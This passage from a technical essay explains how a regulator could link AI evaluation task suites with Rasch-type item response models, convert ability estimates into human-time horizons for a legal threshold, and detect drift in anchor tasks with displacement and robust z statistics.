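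The results depend on the weights. Battauz's software uses the standard normal distribution, which puts the most weight on average systems. A system at 2.05 gets only 12% as much weight as one at the centre, so the link would fit worst at the frontier, where accuracy matters most for a law. A regulator should centre the weights near its legal threshold and state that choice before it sees the results. Weeks also distinguishes the usual version, which assumes that the old difficulties contain no error, from a symmetric version, which compares the curves on both scales. The symmetric version suits a regulator better, because the regulator's old difficulties probably come from another small panel.

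Curve matching can't make up for slopes and difficulties that were poorly estimated from the panel. It also adds little in a Rasch model with one fixed slope, because there it behaves roughly like a weighted average of the anchors' differences in difficulty, with anchors counting more the nearer they are to the centre of the weights used for matching.

### Estimating everything at once

All these methods calibrate each version separately and then convert. Concurrent calibration puts the results from both versions into one table and estimates every ability and difficulty together. Each anchor has a single difficulty, so the two versions share a scale from the start. The software maximises

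$$\ell = \sum_{i,j} w_j \left[k_{ij} \ln P_{ij} + (n_{ij} - k_{ij}) \ln(1 - P_{ij})\right]$$

where system *i* passed task *j* on *k* of *n* runs and *w* is the task's weight. Battauz warns that the combined table can become so large that the estimation is slow or impossible. A panel of 12 systems with about 28,000 runs presents no such difficulty.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does something close to this. To evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted a one-parameter (1PL) model to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It chose the 1PL for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. It weighted five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field, so a 30-question mathematics test can count as much as a set of several hundred problems. CAISI settled on its benchmarks before seeing the results.

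CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so one logit is about 174 points. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 2.65 logits, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 had attempted only some of the hacking challenges in one benchmark, so CAISI used its statistical model to estimate a score of 32% on the full set. A regulator could do the same if a developer withdrew its system partway through the overlap run.

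The choice of benchmarks had a large effect on V4's estimated lag. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was roughly level with models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it was about eight months behind the American frontier. A calibrated scale describes ability on the tasks used to build it, so linking can't settle a disagreement about which tasks to include.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again used 35 models, but with a refreshed suite of 15 benchmarks. CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, added a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, and kept six "historical" benchmarks in the fit although it no longer reports scores on them. Those older results help hold the scale in place, much as anchors do. CAISI also fitted cyber capabilities separately, which avoids assuming that a single ability explains both hacking and mathematics.

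A shift in the whole scale between editions matters little for CAISI's reports, which mainly compare models with each other, but it matters a great deal for a regulator. When the software estimates everything again, new data change the difficulty estimates for old tasks, which in turn change the ability estimates for systems that have run none of the new tasks. This has happened with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, and a later edition gives it 142.7. The change is tiny, but a developer whose licence depended on an old result could reasonably object to any change that its own system had not caused.

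Concurrent calibration also hides inconsistencies between the anchors. If a task has become easier because its solution leaked, concurrent calibration still estimates a single difficulty for it, which distorts the estimates for other tasks and systems. Separate calibration produces two difficulty estimates for each anchor, and the regulator needs to compare them to check for drift and decide whether to remove a task.

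### Holding the anchors fixed

Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the anchors at their old difficulties and estimates only the difficulties of the new tasks and the abilities of the systems that ran them. In the example, the software would hold the six anchors at −1.0, −0.2 and so on, and would place the system near 2.05 without a separate link constant. Old results don't change, and new results are on the old scale from the start.

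Habba and colleagues tested the method on AI benchmarks in the study comparing ways of choosing anchors. They used two collections of results, one covering 395 models on six benchmarks and the other 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They added the benchmarks or subjects one at a time, kept the earlier anchors fixed, and predicted each test model's accuracy on all of the newest one. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, the predictions were off by two to three percentage points on average, and the error stayed stable as the suite grew. Concurrent calibration was no more accurate and needed more computation as the suite grew. On the six-benchmark collection, both methods' model rankings correlated with the full results at 0.97 using 200 anchors per dataset and 0.94 using 100.

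The effect of a two- or three-point error on the horizon depends on the success rate. Near 50%, an error of 2.5 percentage points is about 0.1 logits, or a tenth of a horizon at slope 1. Near 90%, it is about 0.28 logits, or roughly a third of a horizon. These benchmarks also consist of short questions, and a regulator with 70 anchors in its whole suite can't use 100 for every dataset.

The number of systems is a bigger obstacle. On the six-benchmark collection, Habba and colleagues got unstable predictions with 25 reference models and needed about 100 for reliable ones. On MMLU, 25 were enough. The difference may come from content, since MMLU's subjects share one multiple-choice format, while the six benchmarks range from school arithmetic to common-sense reasoning. A regulator's suite, which mixes software, research and security work, is probably closer to the six-benchmark collection.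 However, their model has several abilities per system and a slope for each question on each ability, so it needs far more data than a Rasch model.

A software default can also bias the method. The standard normal convention sets the new reference systems' average ability to zero on the old scale. If the panel is stronger than that, the software will underestimate its ability, rate the new tasks as too easy, and give every later system too low a score. The same assumption pulls individual results toward the assumed average. If the anchors place a system at 2.05 with a standard error of 0.3, combining that with a standard normal assumption gives 1.88. With a standard error of 0.12, the figure is 2.02. The remedy is to estimate the panel's average and spread along with the new difficulties.

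Even when the software is set up correctly, fixed-parameter calibration treats the old difficulties as exact. If an anchor's first calibration was wrong by half a logit, later data can't correct it, so the error remains for as long as the anchor stays in the suite. If a task's difficulty has changed since its first calibration, the change appears as a change in the systems' estimated ability.

### What a dozen systems can support

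Most of these methods come in simple and elaborate forms, and the elaborate ones need results from more AI systems than a regulator is likely to have. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated results under three common item response models, using task characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, and tested how well four estimation tools recovered the known values. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical tools could become infeasible on very large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could give unreliable estimates of task characteristics and unreliable rankings when there were few AI systems or when their abilities were not normally distributed.

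A suite of 230 tasks, or 390 during an overlap, is small enough for the classical tools. But the regulator's panel of models is tiny and unevenly spread, so the finding about small and irregular groups of models applies directly. That finding comes from simulated answers to benchmark questions, which are only a rough guide to agents doing long tasks.

Extra runs don't solve the problem. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries to one model reduce noise without adding independent test-takers. As GPT-5's results suggested, a system often passes or fails the same task every time, so a sixth attempt may add no information to the first.

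A rough calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose systems have particular strengths and weaknesses on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of one logit, and that a typical run gives 0.2 units of information. The variance of a task's estimated difficulty is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{0.2\,R}\right)$$

for *N* systems with *R* runs each.

| Systems | Runs per system | Standard error of difficulty |
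|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.28 |

Doubling the number of systems helps more than giving each of the original 12 a hundred runs.

The choice between a Rasch model and a 2PL therefore depends mainly on how many parameters the regulator can estimate from the panel's data. With 390 tasks and 12 systems, the Rasch model has 401 free parameters and the 2PL has 790. Each task's curve is fitted to results from only 12 systems. The following figures assume six runs per system, a true slope of 1 and abilities that the regulator already knows, which makes them optimistic.

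| Human time of task | Standard error of difficulty, slope fixed | Standard error of difficulty, slope estimated | Standard error of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 45 hours | 0.44 | 1.26 | 0.57 |

Estimating the slope adds little error on the eight-hour task, because the panel includes systems both above and below its difficulty. On the 45-hour task, it nearly triples the error. Every system in the panel is well below that task's difficulty, so the software has to extrapolate from a handful of successes, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the difficulty. At slope 1, an error of 1.26 logits corresponds to a factor of 3.5 in task length. The 2PL is least reliable on these long tasks, which are the reason for the refresh.

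The Rasch model gives stable estimates, but it introduces bias by giving every task the same slope. Tasks surely differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones, and the model misplaces those that don't fit. On the 45-hour task, however, the fixed slope gives the smaller total error unless the true slope is below about 0.43 or above 1.57. With 36 systems spread in the same way, those limits would be 0.67 and 1.33. A regulator that accumulates results from several dozen systems could therefore reconsider the choice after a few refreshes.

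The Rasch model has another advantage for an oddly shaped panel. Take two tasks and look only at systems that passed exactly one of them. The odds that the task passed was the first are

$$\frac{P_1(1-P_2)}{(1-P_1)P_2} = \frac{e^{\theta - b_1}}{e^{\theta - b_2}} = e^{\,b_2 - b_1}$$

The ability *θ* cancels out, so for the first and third anchors of the example, with old difficulties of −1.0 and 0.4, the odds are about 4 to 1 for weak and strong systems alike. Software can use this property to estimate difficulties without assuming anything about how abilities are distributed, which removes one of the problems that Jiang and colleagues found. If each task has its own slope, ability no longer cancels and the distribution of abilities in the panel matters again. The argument also depends on the model being right, and in particular on a single ability explaining the results.

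Experience with more complicated models supports the cautious choice. The tinyBenchmarks method uses item response theory with up to 15 abilities per model to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from about 100 questions. Li and colleagues found that it fitted its data from 395 models poorly on all five benchmarks they examined, scoring above 360 on an index where anything above 0.10 counts as poor. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) tested the same approach on larger models and found that its rankings could reverse 12% of the pairwise comparisons in the full results, with relatively more reversals among the stronger models. Reversals near the top of the scale are the most serious for a legal threshold. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses the simpler Rasch model, as CAISI does, to calibrate language models and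 questions.

METR's January refresh, which seemed to stretch the scale, is the best argument against linking old and new tasks with a single constant. But METR uses human completion time as its measure of a task's difficulty, so any mismatch between the two in the new tasks distorts the horizons. Calibration estimates difficulty from passes and failures instead, which would correct for much of that mismatch. A stretch would remain if strong systems had an advantage on the new tasks that their results on the old ones didn't predict.

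The regulator can test for such a stretch by estimating one common slope for all the new tasks while keeping the old tasks' slope at 1. This uses the whole panel and needs far less data than estimating a slope for each task. If the estimate is clearly different from 1, the conversion needs both *A* and *B*, not just a constant. If it is uncertain and close to 1, the regulator should use the constant and publish the alternative result next to it.

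Separate Rasch calibrations joined by a link constant are more practical for the official conversion than the alternatives because old results stay the same, reviewers can inspect each anchor's two difficulties, and a developer's lawyer can check the constant with a calculator. Concurrent calibration of the same data is a useful second check. Under a Rasch model the two methods should nearly agree, so a large gap would point to a faulty anchor or a system that had changed.

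Each later refresh adds another constant. To convert a result from the third version to the first, the regulator adds together the constants linking the third version to the second and the second to the first. The errors also accumulate. If each constant had an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, linking alone would add a standard error of 0.2 logits to a result carried back through four refreshes. Battauz notes that equating software generally does not report standard errors for these conversions, so a regulator would have to require them. She also shows how to combine several routes between the same two versions. If the first and third versions share a few tasks, the regulator can link them directly, compare the result with the route through the second version, and average the two if they agree.

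## Converting the common scale into hours of human work

Linking expresses a system's ability in logits, such as 2.05 for the system in the example, but the legal threshold is 16 hours. The regulator therefore needs a rule for converting logits into human time, and that rule must remain valid when the tasks or the people who time them change.

### Two ways to arrive at hours

METR's horizons come out directly in hours because its curve uses the time a task takes humans as the measure of difficulty. Without linking, two versions of a suite share this scale only if tasks of the same length are equally hard for AI systems in both. Suppose every system's log odds of success fall by half a logit each time task length doubles, and a regulator replaces its whole suite with tasks half a logit easier than old tasks of the same length. Every system would then do as well on the new tasks as on old ones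 half as long, and every horizon would double.

Alternatively, the regulator can convert in two steps, first estimating difficulties from passes and failures and linking them, then working out how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian call the general idea "capability anchoring". They fitted a Rasch model, then fitted a curve to the difficulties, and found the result nearly as accurate as their own models, which estimate everything together. Psychometricians call models that predict difficulty from a question's features explanatory item response models. An early one, Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973, makes difficulty a weighted sum of the features, with no residual. Tasks of the same length differ too much in difficulty for that, so a regulator's version needs a residual for each task.

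With the replaced suite, linking would show that the new tasks are half a logit easier than their lengths suggest, and every system would keep its ability. Its horizon would also stay the same if the regulator kept the relation between time and difficulty that it had estimated from the old tasks. If the regulator re-estimated that relation from the new tasks alone, every horizon would double, as under METR's direct fit. The regulator should therefore fix the relation when legislators set the line, and treat any later change to the relation as a change to the line.

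On a single unchanged suite, choosing between the direct fit and the conversion from the common scale makes little difference to how systems compare. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates, which don't use the conversion to hours, and reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The direct fit is simpler, which is a good reason for a research group to prefer it, but that doesn't help a regulator whose tasks keep changing.

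### The conversion formula

The two-step conversion describes the difficulty *b* of task *j*, which has human time *t*, as

$$b_j = c + g\log_2 t_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here *c* is the difficulty of a typical one-hour task and *g* is the difficulty added by each doubling of human time. The remainder *ε* is whatever makes this task harder or easier than others of its length. A system has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability *θ*, so its horizon *h* is the human time at which typical difficulty equals ability:

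$$c + g\log_2 h = \theta \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad h = 2^{(\theta - c)/g}$$

In the example, a typical one-hour task has a difficulty of 0 and each doubling of task length adds half a logit, so difficulty is 0.5 × log₂(hours). The legal line of 16 hours is four doublings, so its difficulty is 2.0. The system's ability of 2.05 corresponds to 4.1 doublings, which gives a horizon of 2^4.1, or about 17.1 hours. If the regulator had forgotten the link constant and used an ability of 1.45, it would have reported 7.5 hours.

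The system is 7% above the threshold. METR (2026) says, in a note on the limits of its measure, that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Because the formula divides by *g*, a weak relation between time and difficulty magnifies every error. An error of 0.1 logits in the ability estimate changes the horizon by 15% when *g* is half a logit per doubling, and by 32% when *g* is a quarter of a logit.

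The direction of the regression also matters. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted a 2PL model to results from several benchmarks and compared the difficulties with the human times of METR's original 170 tasks. They found a good straight-line relation, with an R² of 0.81. They predicted time from difficulty and calculated that each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. Predicting difficulty from time and inverting the formula would give a factor of 2.74 on the same data. For a system two units above the average task, the horizon would be 5.1 times the average task's length with the first factor and 7.5 times with the second.

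Liu and colleagues predicted time from difficulty, which suited their aim of estimating how long untimed tasks would take people. On a set of hacking challenges, 92% of their predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human times. A time horizon instead concerns how often a system succeeds at tasks of a given length, which calls for predicting difficulty from time. A regulator also shouldn't use AI results to fill in missing human times. Any task that was hard for AI systems would then count as long, even if people could do it quickly, and the hours would no longer measure human work.

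### Why the spread of difficulty shortens the 80% horizon

Take tasks whose typical difficulty equals a system's ability. On a task one logit harder than typical, the system succeeds 27% of the time, and on a task one logit easier, 73%. The average is still 50%. The same holds for any size of remainder, because

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}} = 1$$

If remainders are symmetric, so that harder and easier tasks balance, the 50% horizon doesn't depend on how widely they spread.

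At 80%, the effects of harder and easier tasks no longer cancel. A task one logit harder than typical cuts the chance of success from 80% to 60%, but a task one logit easier raises it only to 92%, for an average of 76%. The system needs shorter tasks to get back to 80%. The horizons for the example system, with normally distributed remainders, are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the remainder | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
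|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 1 logit | 17.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 2 logits | 17.1 hours | 47 minutes |

A wide spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length is realistic. If human time alone set the odds of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs by one system at one task would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian counted 83%, although part of the excess may come from particular systems being good or bad at particular tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with an item response model that allows for this spread. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Moss's model separates success on a typical task from average success over all tasks of a given length, and switching between the two changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

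A statute that used an 80% horizon would have to specify which of these it meant. Completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time ordinarily means an average over all such tasks, so the regulator would have to estimate the spread in their difficulty and include it. It would first have to subtract the error in its difficulty estimates, which makes tasks look more varied than they are. METR's direct fit already includes the spread because it uses pass rates on every task, so its curve is shallower. With a spread of one logit, the example's slope of 0.5 logits per doubling of task length would appear as about 0.42. METR reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on its own suite. It considers the relation between task length and success too weak for a meaningful horizon if more than half the models tested on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25.

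The 50% horizon moves if the remainders are skewed. Suppose a tenth of the tasks at every length are broken and no system can pass them. The system in the example would then need to pass 56% of the sound tasks to reach 50% overall, and its horizon would fall from 17.1 hours to 12.6. A small share of impossible tasks can therefore bring a developer below a legal threshold, so the regulator needs to find them before it fits the conversion.

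### Where a straight line may fail

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relation was close to a straight line, apart from the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. Overhead may explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

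For a 16-hour threshold, a bend in the relation between task length and difficulty hardly matters at a few minutes but would matter above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation stays straight beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. If each doubling of task length beyond 16 hours added only 0.1 logits of difficulty, an ability of 2.05 would correspond to 22.6 hours instead of 17.1, and small errors in estimated ability would cause very large errors in the horizon.

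The two-step conversion makes it easier to check whether the new 30- to 60-hour tasks continue the old line. The regulator estimates their difficulty without using their human times, so it can plot difficulty against human time and compare the result with the old line. METR's direct fit assumes a straight line from the start.

The relation may also differ between fields. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, gives an estimated human time for each task. Of the tasks it rated hard for people, 76% were also hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those it rated easy, partly because the agents had trouble perceiving the screen and interacting with it. A regulator that added computer-use tasks to its suite would have to fit a separate relation for them or accept that hours predict difficulty less well.

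### When the human times change

Hours are a less stable unit than they look, because the human time for a task depends on who did it, what help they had, and which attempts the regulator counted. With METR's direct fit, changing any of these shifts every horizon. A fixed two-step conversion avoids this because it estimates a system's ability only from passes and failures.

The simplest case is a correction to the human times, such as METR's January revision of 26 tasks. If a regulator doubled the times of 26 tasks out of 228, and those tasks were spread evenly along the scale, horizons from a direct fit would rise by about 8%, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 3.7's total increase in January.

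A new pool of people could have a larger effect. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the staff who maintained the code fixed them five to 18 times faster. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times predicted. The comparison covered only a handful of issues, but a gap that large could change which side of a legal threshold a system falls on. For the system in the example, a pool that worked 7% faster would bring a directly fitted horizon below 16 hours.

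A regulator that wanted to keep refitting its horizons could measure the difference in speed between the old and new pools by timing the new pool on some anchor tasks, but individual times vary a great deal. Given the variation METR found, estimating the ratio of the pools' speeds with a standard error of 10% would take about 120 successful timings from each pool. METR's original study had 286 successful timings across all its tasks longer than a minute.

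AI tools will make a stable pool harder to keep. Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts at HCAST tasks that used forbidden AI tools, but the people who set the pass marks for RE-Bench could use AI. METR fixes the length of RE-Bench problems at eight hours, so any help from AI raised the pass mark instead of shortening the time, which would make the problems harder for the AI systems. If professionals worked with AI on all the tasks and took half as long, the system in the example would have a directly fitted horizon of 8.6 hours and would no longer need a licence, so the legal limit would loosen as AI tools improved.

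Tools may also speed up some tasks more than others. If they cut one-hour tasks to 15 minutes but 16-hour tasks only to eight hours, the two-logit difference in difficulty between them would span five doublings of working time instead of four. Each doubling would then add 0.4 logits instead of 0.5, so no single correction factor could convert the new hours back to the old ones.

Fixing the conversion avoids these problems but makes the unit historical. "Sixteen hours" would mean sixteen hours for the professionals who were timed on the first version of the suite, without AI assistance. A court can apply that definition if the statute states it, much as a price index refers to a base year. With a fixed conversion, the regulator also doesn't have to keep finding skilled professionals who are still used to working without AI.

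The rule for failed attempts needs fixing too. Kwa and colleagues count only successful attempts, and they warn that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because often fewer than half of the attempts at those tasks succeed. Their payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to other tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied METR's method to the human participants, they got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid participants for up to eight hours per task.

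METR later adjusted for human failures in its comparison of fields. On the original version of OSWorld, where people succeeded 72% of the time, it divided human times by the success rate, which lengthened them by 38%. By the same rule, an eight-hour task that 40% of people complete would count as 20 hours. Either rule is defensible, but switching rules between versions would move a system across the threshold.

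### Noise at the long end of the suite

Even with the same people and rules, human times are imprecise. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging several timings of the same task reduces this noise. Researchers' estimates are less precise, with about 80% falling within a factor of four, and METR relied on them for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

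The tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate share of overestimates, so noise doesn't cancel out at the top of the suite. Suppose true lengths centre on two hours, with about two thirds of tasks between 27 minutes and nine hours. Given METR's figure for the error in estimates, a task that a researcher estimated at 30 hours would typically take about 12. If the 30-hour figure came from four timings instead, the task would typically take about 25 hours.

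The noise also flattens the relation between time and difficulty, because it spreads out the recorded times without changing how hard the tasks are. In the example, suppose the average task takes four hours and noise makes up a fifth of the variation in recorded log times. The regulator would find 0.4 logits per doubling of time instead of 0.5, and would convert an ability of 2.05 to 24.7 hours. The noise also makes METR's fitted curves shallower, which lengthens strong systems' 50% horizons and shortens 80% horizons. The fitting error that METR corrected in March had the same effects.

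METR tried to measure the effect with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). METR added extra noise to the human times, refitted the horizons on 200 simulated datasets at each noise level, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose unadjusted 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes under the standard fit, were as follows.

| Curve fitted | Adjusted 50% horizon | Change | Adjusted 80% horizon | Change |
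|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Standard curve with success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| One slope shared by all systems | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

These figures are very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR therefore couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% in the horizons of frontier models. Before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise had made little difference to 50% horizons. The fit with a shared slope barely changed after the adjustment, because its 50% horizon was already about 8 hours 20 minutes, close to where the other curves ended up. This gives a regulator another reason to prefer a common slope when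 few systems and few long tasks are available.

METR also tried a simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that wild overestimates of the length of long tasks don't explain their results. A regulator with a 16-hour threshold couldn't adopt the cap, because that would leave no tasks near the threshold.

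How much to correct depends on the kind of error in the human times. With classical error, the recorded time scatters around the true one, as a single person's timing does. With Berkson error, the true time scatters around an assigned value, as the real lengths of the RE-Bench problems presumably scatter around the eight hours that METR assigned to all of them. Only classical error makes long recorded times too long on average. An experienced estimator who has already allowed for this tendency produces error closer to the Berkson kind, so a SIMEX correction, which assumes classical error, would cut the horizon too far. The kind of error can also affect whether systems appear more likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao tested this with METR's repeated runs and found that the answer for the current suite depends on how METR obtained its human times.

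More timings would help, but they take a lot of professional time. Suppose the regulator wanted three successful timings for each of 30 new tasks that take about 45 hours, and half of all attempts failed after taking just as long. It would need about 8,100 hours of work, more than three times the 2,529 hours in Kwa and colleagues' entire study. Timing only ten of the 30 tasks would take 2,700 hours and would reliably detect a systematic error in the estimates only if the error were at least about a factor of two.

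For a 16-hour line, the regulator can avoid most of this cost. Once the conversion is fixed, new tasks don't need human times, because their difficulties come from AI systems' results. The regulator does need accurate human times for the old tasks near the line, roughly those that take four to 30 hours, and should collect them before it fixes the conversion. It needs accurate times for week-long tasks only if legislators want to set a line in that range.

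## Checking whether the anchor tasks have drifted

The link constant of 0.60 is right only if none of the six anchor tasks has drifted, meaning become easier or harder for systems of the same ability, since the regulator first calibrated them. In the example, subtracting each anchor's new difficulty from its old one gives 0.45, 0.55, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 and 1.10 logits. The first five differences agree to within 0.2 logits. The sixth is nearly twice the next largest, so that task has become much easier relative to the others. The system's legal status depends on whether the regulator keeps it as an anchor.

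### Why an anchor drifts

The best-known cause of drift is a leak. If a task's solution enters the training data, the task becomes easier for models trained afterwards but not for earlier ones. One developer's systems may benefit more from the leak than another's.

Developers may also train on similar tasks without seeing the anchor tasks. Again, only newer models improve, but the gain extends to every task of that kind, including those nobody outside the agency has seen. The corresponding causes in schools are curriculum changes and overexposed questions, which can distort the link between two tests (He, 2019).

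Changes on the regulator's side affect both old and new models. A new scaffold with a better file editor helps mostly on tasks that involve a lot of editing. Faster servers let more runs finish within the time limit. A software package update can break a task, so that every system fails it from that date on. Corrected scoring changes results only on the corrected tasks. Closing a loophole makes a task harder for systems that exploited it, and accepting a valid answer that the old code rejected makes a task easier.

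| Cause | Tasks affected | Do results change for a stored open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked solution | One task or family, which becomes easier | No |
| Training on similar tasks | A whole type of work, including unseen tasks | No |
| New scaffold or tools | Tasks that depend on the changed tool | Yes |
| Changed infrastructure | Tasks near a time limit, or with a broken component | Yes |
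| Corrected scoring | Only the corrected tasks, in either direction | Yes, until the regulator rescores the old runs |

A regulator should therefore rerun its stored models on the anchors at every refresh. If the stored models' results have changed by more than chance would explain, the cause is the regulator's software or scoring. If only newer models' results have changed, the cause is a leak or training. If the regulator keeps the full output of every run, it can apply a corrected scoring rule to the old runs and so remove the effect of the correction.

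Results can also reveal scoring faults that nobody has reported. Stronger systems normally pass a task more often than weaker ones, so if they pass it less often, the scoring may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They fitted each question's results twice, first assuming that an extremely strong model would always match the official answer and then that it never would, and ranked the questions by how much better the second assumption fitted. Excluding questions without a clear best answer, 95% of the top 200 were judged, mostly by other AI models, to have a wrong official answer. A panel of 12 systems could reveal only the most obvious cases.

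### Displacement

The simplest measure of drift is displacement, the gap between an anchor's expected difficulty and the difficulty that current results imply. With separate calibrations and a link constant *B*, the displacement of anchor *j* is

$$d_j = \left(b_j^{\text{old}} - b_j^{\text{new}}\right) - B$$

A positive displacement means the task has become easier. With *B* at 0.60, the six displacements are −0.15, −0.05, −0.20, 0, −0.10 and 0.50. They must add up to zero because *B* is the average of the differences, so the sixth anchor's shift has made four of the others appear slightly harder.

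Stahl and Muckle (2007), in *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, simulated this effect by altering answers so that 10%, 20% or 50% of a test's questions drifted. When all the drift ran in one direction, the unaltered questions always appeared to drift the other way. This false drift was large enough to look significant only when half the questions had drifted, a situation they compare to a serious security breach. In the example, if three anchors had leaked and become 0.6 logits easier, the leaked ones would show displacements of about 0.3 and the sound ones about −0.3. The regulator could not tell from the displacements alone which three had leaked.

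*Displacement measures*, part of the manual for the widely used Rasch program Winsteps, recommends a more careful calculation when the stakes are high. The analyst stops holding the suspect anchor's difficulty fixed, gives the anchor a weight of zero, and estimates its difficulty on the scale defined by the other anchors. The first five differences average 0.50, so by this method the sixth anchor has drifted by 0.60 logits instead of 0.50.

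Common limits for displacement are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 logits. *How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) traces the 0.5 limit partly to an argument that question difficulties usually span about five logits, so half a logit is a tenth of the range. Two American medical boards use 0.6, which usually flags 10 to 25% of anchors at the family medicine board. At the paediatrics board, it flags 5 to 15% on the largest exams and 10 to 30% on subspecialty exams, which have far fewer candidates.

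These limits work poorly for AI task suites. In the example, half a logit separates an eight-hour task from a 16-hour task, so if every anchor drifted by that much in the same direction, the measured horizon would double or halve. The limit is acceptable only when displacements are random and mostly cancel out.

A small panel would also produce many false alarms. In the earlier calculation, a task's difficulty had a standard error of about 0.39 logits with 12 systems and six runs each. If the old and new difficulties came from two different panels of that size, the difference would have a standard error of 0.55, and chance alone would push 36% of stable anchors past the 0.5 limit, or about 25 of the 70 anchors in the 230-task design. If both came from the same 12 systems, the systems' particular strengths and weaknesses would cancel, reducing the standard error to 0.37 and the share of false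 alarms to 18%. Real anchors would agree far less closely than the first five in the example, so drift would be harder to spot than it is there.

### Robust z

A fixed limit in logits doesn't account for noise in the estimates. A standard z-score does, by dividing each anchor's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, but an outlier inflates the standard deviation and so lowers its own z-score. The sixth anchor's z-score is 1.96, and with six anchors no z-score can exceed 2.04, however far a task has drifted.

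Huynh and Meyer (2010), in *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items in Item Response Theory*, describe a statistic that several American states have used in their school tests. It replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the lower and upper quartiles:

$$z_j = \frac{D_j - \text{median}(D)}{0.74 \times \text{IQR}(D)}$$

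*D* is the difference between an anchor's two difficulties. In a normal distribution, 0.74 times the IQR equals the standard deviation, so analysts can read the result like an ordinary z-score. In the example, the median is 0.525 and the quartiles are 0.45 and 0.60, which gives the sixth anchor a robust z of

$$\frac{1.10 - 0.525}{0.74 \times 0.15} = 5.2$$

The other five are all between −1.2 and 0.7. With so few anchors, the results also depend on how quartiles are defined. The default rule in most spreadsheets gives an IQR of 0.125 and a robust z of 6.2.

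The usual cut-offs are 1.96, which should flag 5% of stable tasks, and 2.7, which matches a common textbook rule for outliers and should flag 0.7%. *Detection of Outliers in Anchor Items Using Modified Rasch Fit Statistics* (Liu, Jurich and colleagues, 2021) also tests 1.645. In simulations of more complex models, reviewed in *Finding Stability* (Steedle, 2022), the false-alarm rate was 8 to 13%. At that rate, a regulator with 70 stable anchors would wrongly discard six to nine of them. At 2.7, it would expect to wrongly discard about one every other refresh if the differences were normally distributed.

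### Comparing groups and comparing curves

Examiners have a separate set of tools for finding questions that favour one group of candidates over another of equal ability, a problem they call differential item functioning. The Mantel-Haenszel test is the best known. The regulator can treat the systems that first calibrated an anchor as one group and those in the overlap run as the other, and sort both into bands by their results on the other anchors. In band *k*, the newer systems have *A* passes and *B* failures, the earlier systems have *C* passes and *D* failures, and *N* is the total number of runs. The common odds ratio is

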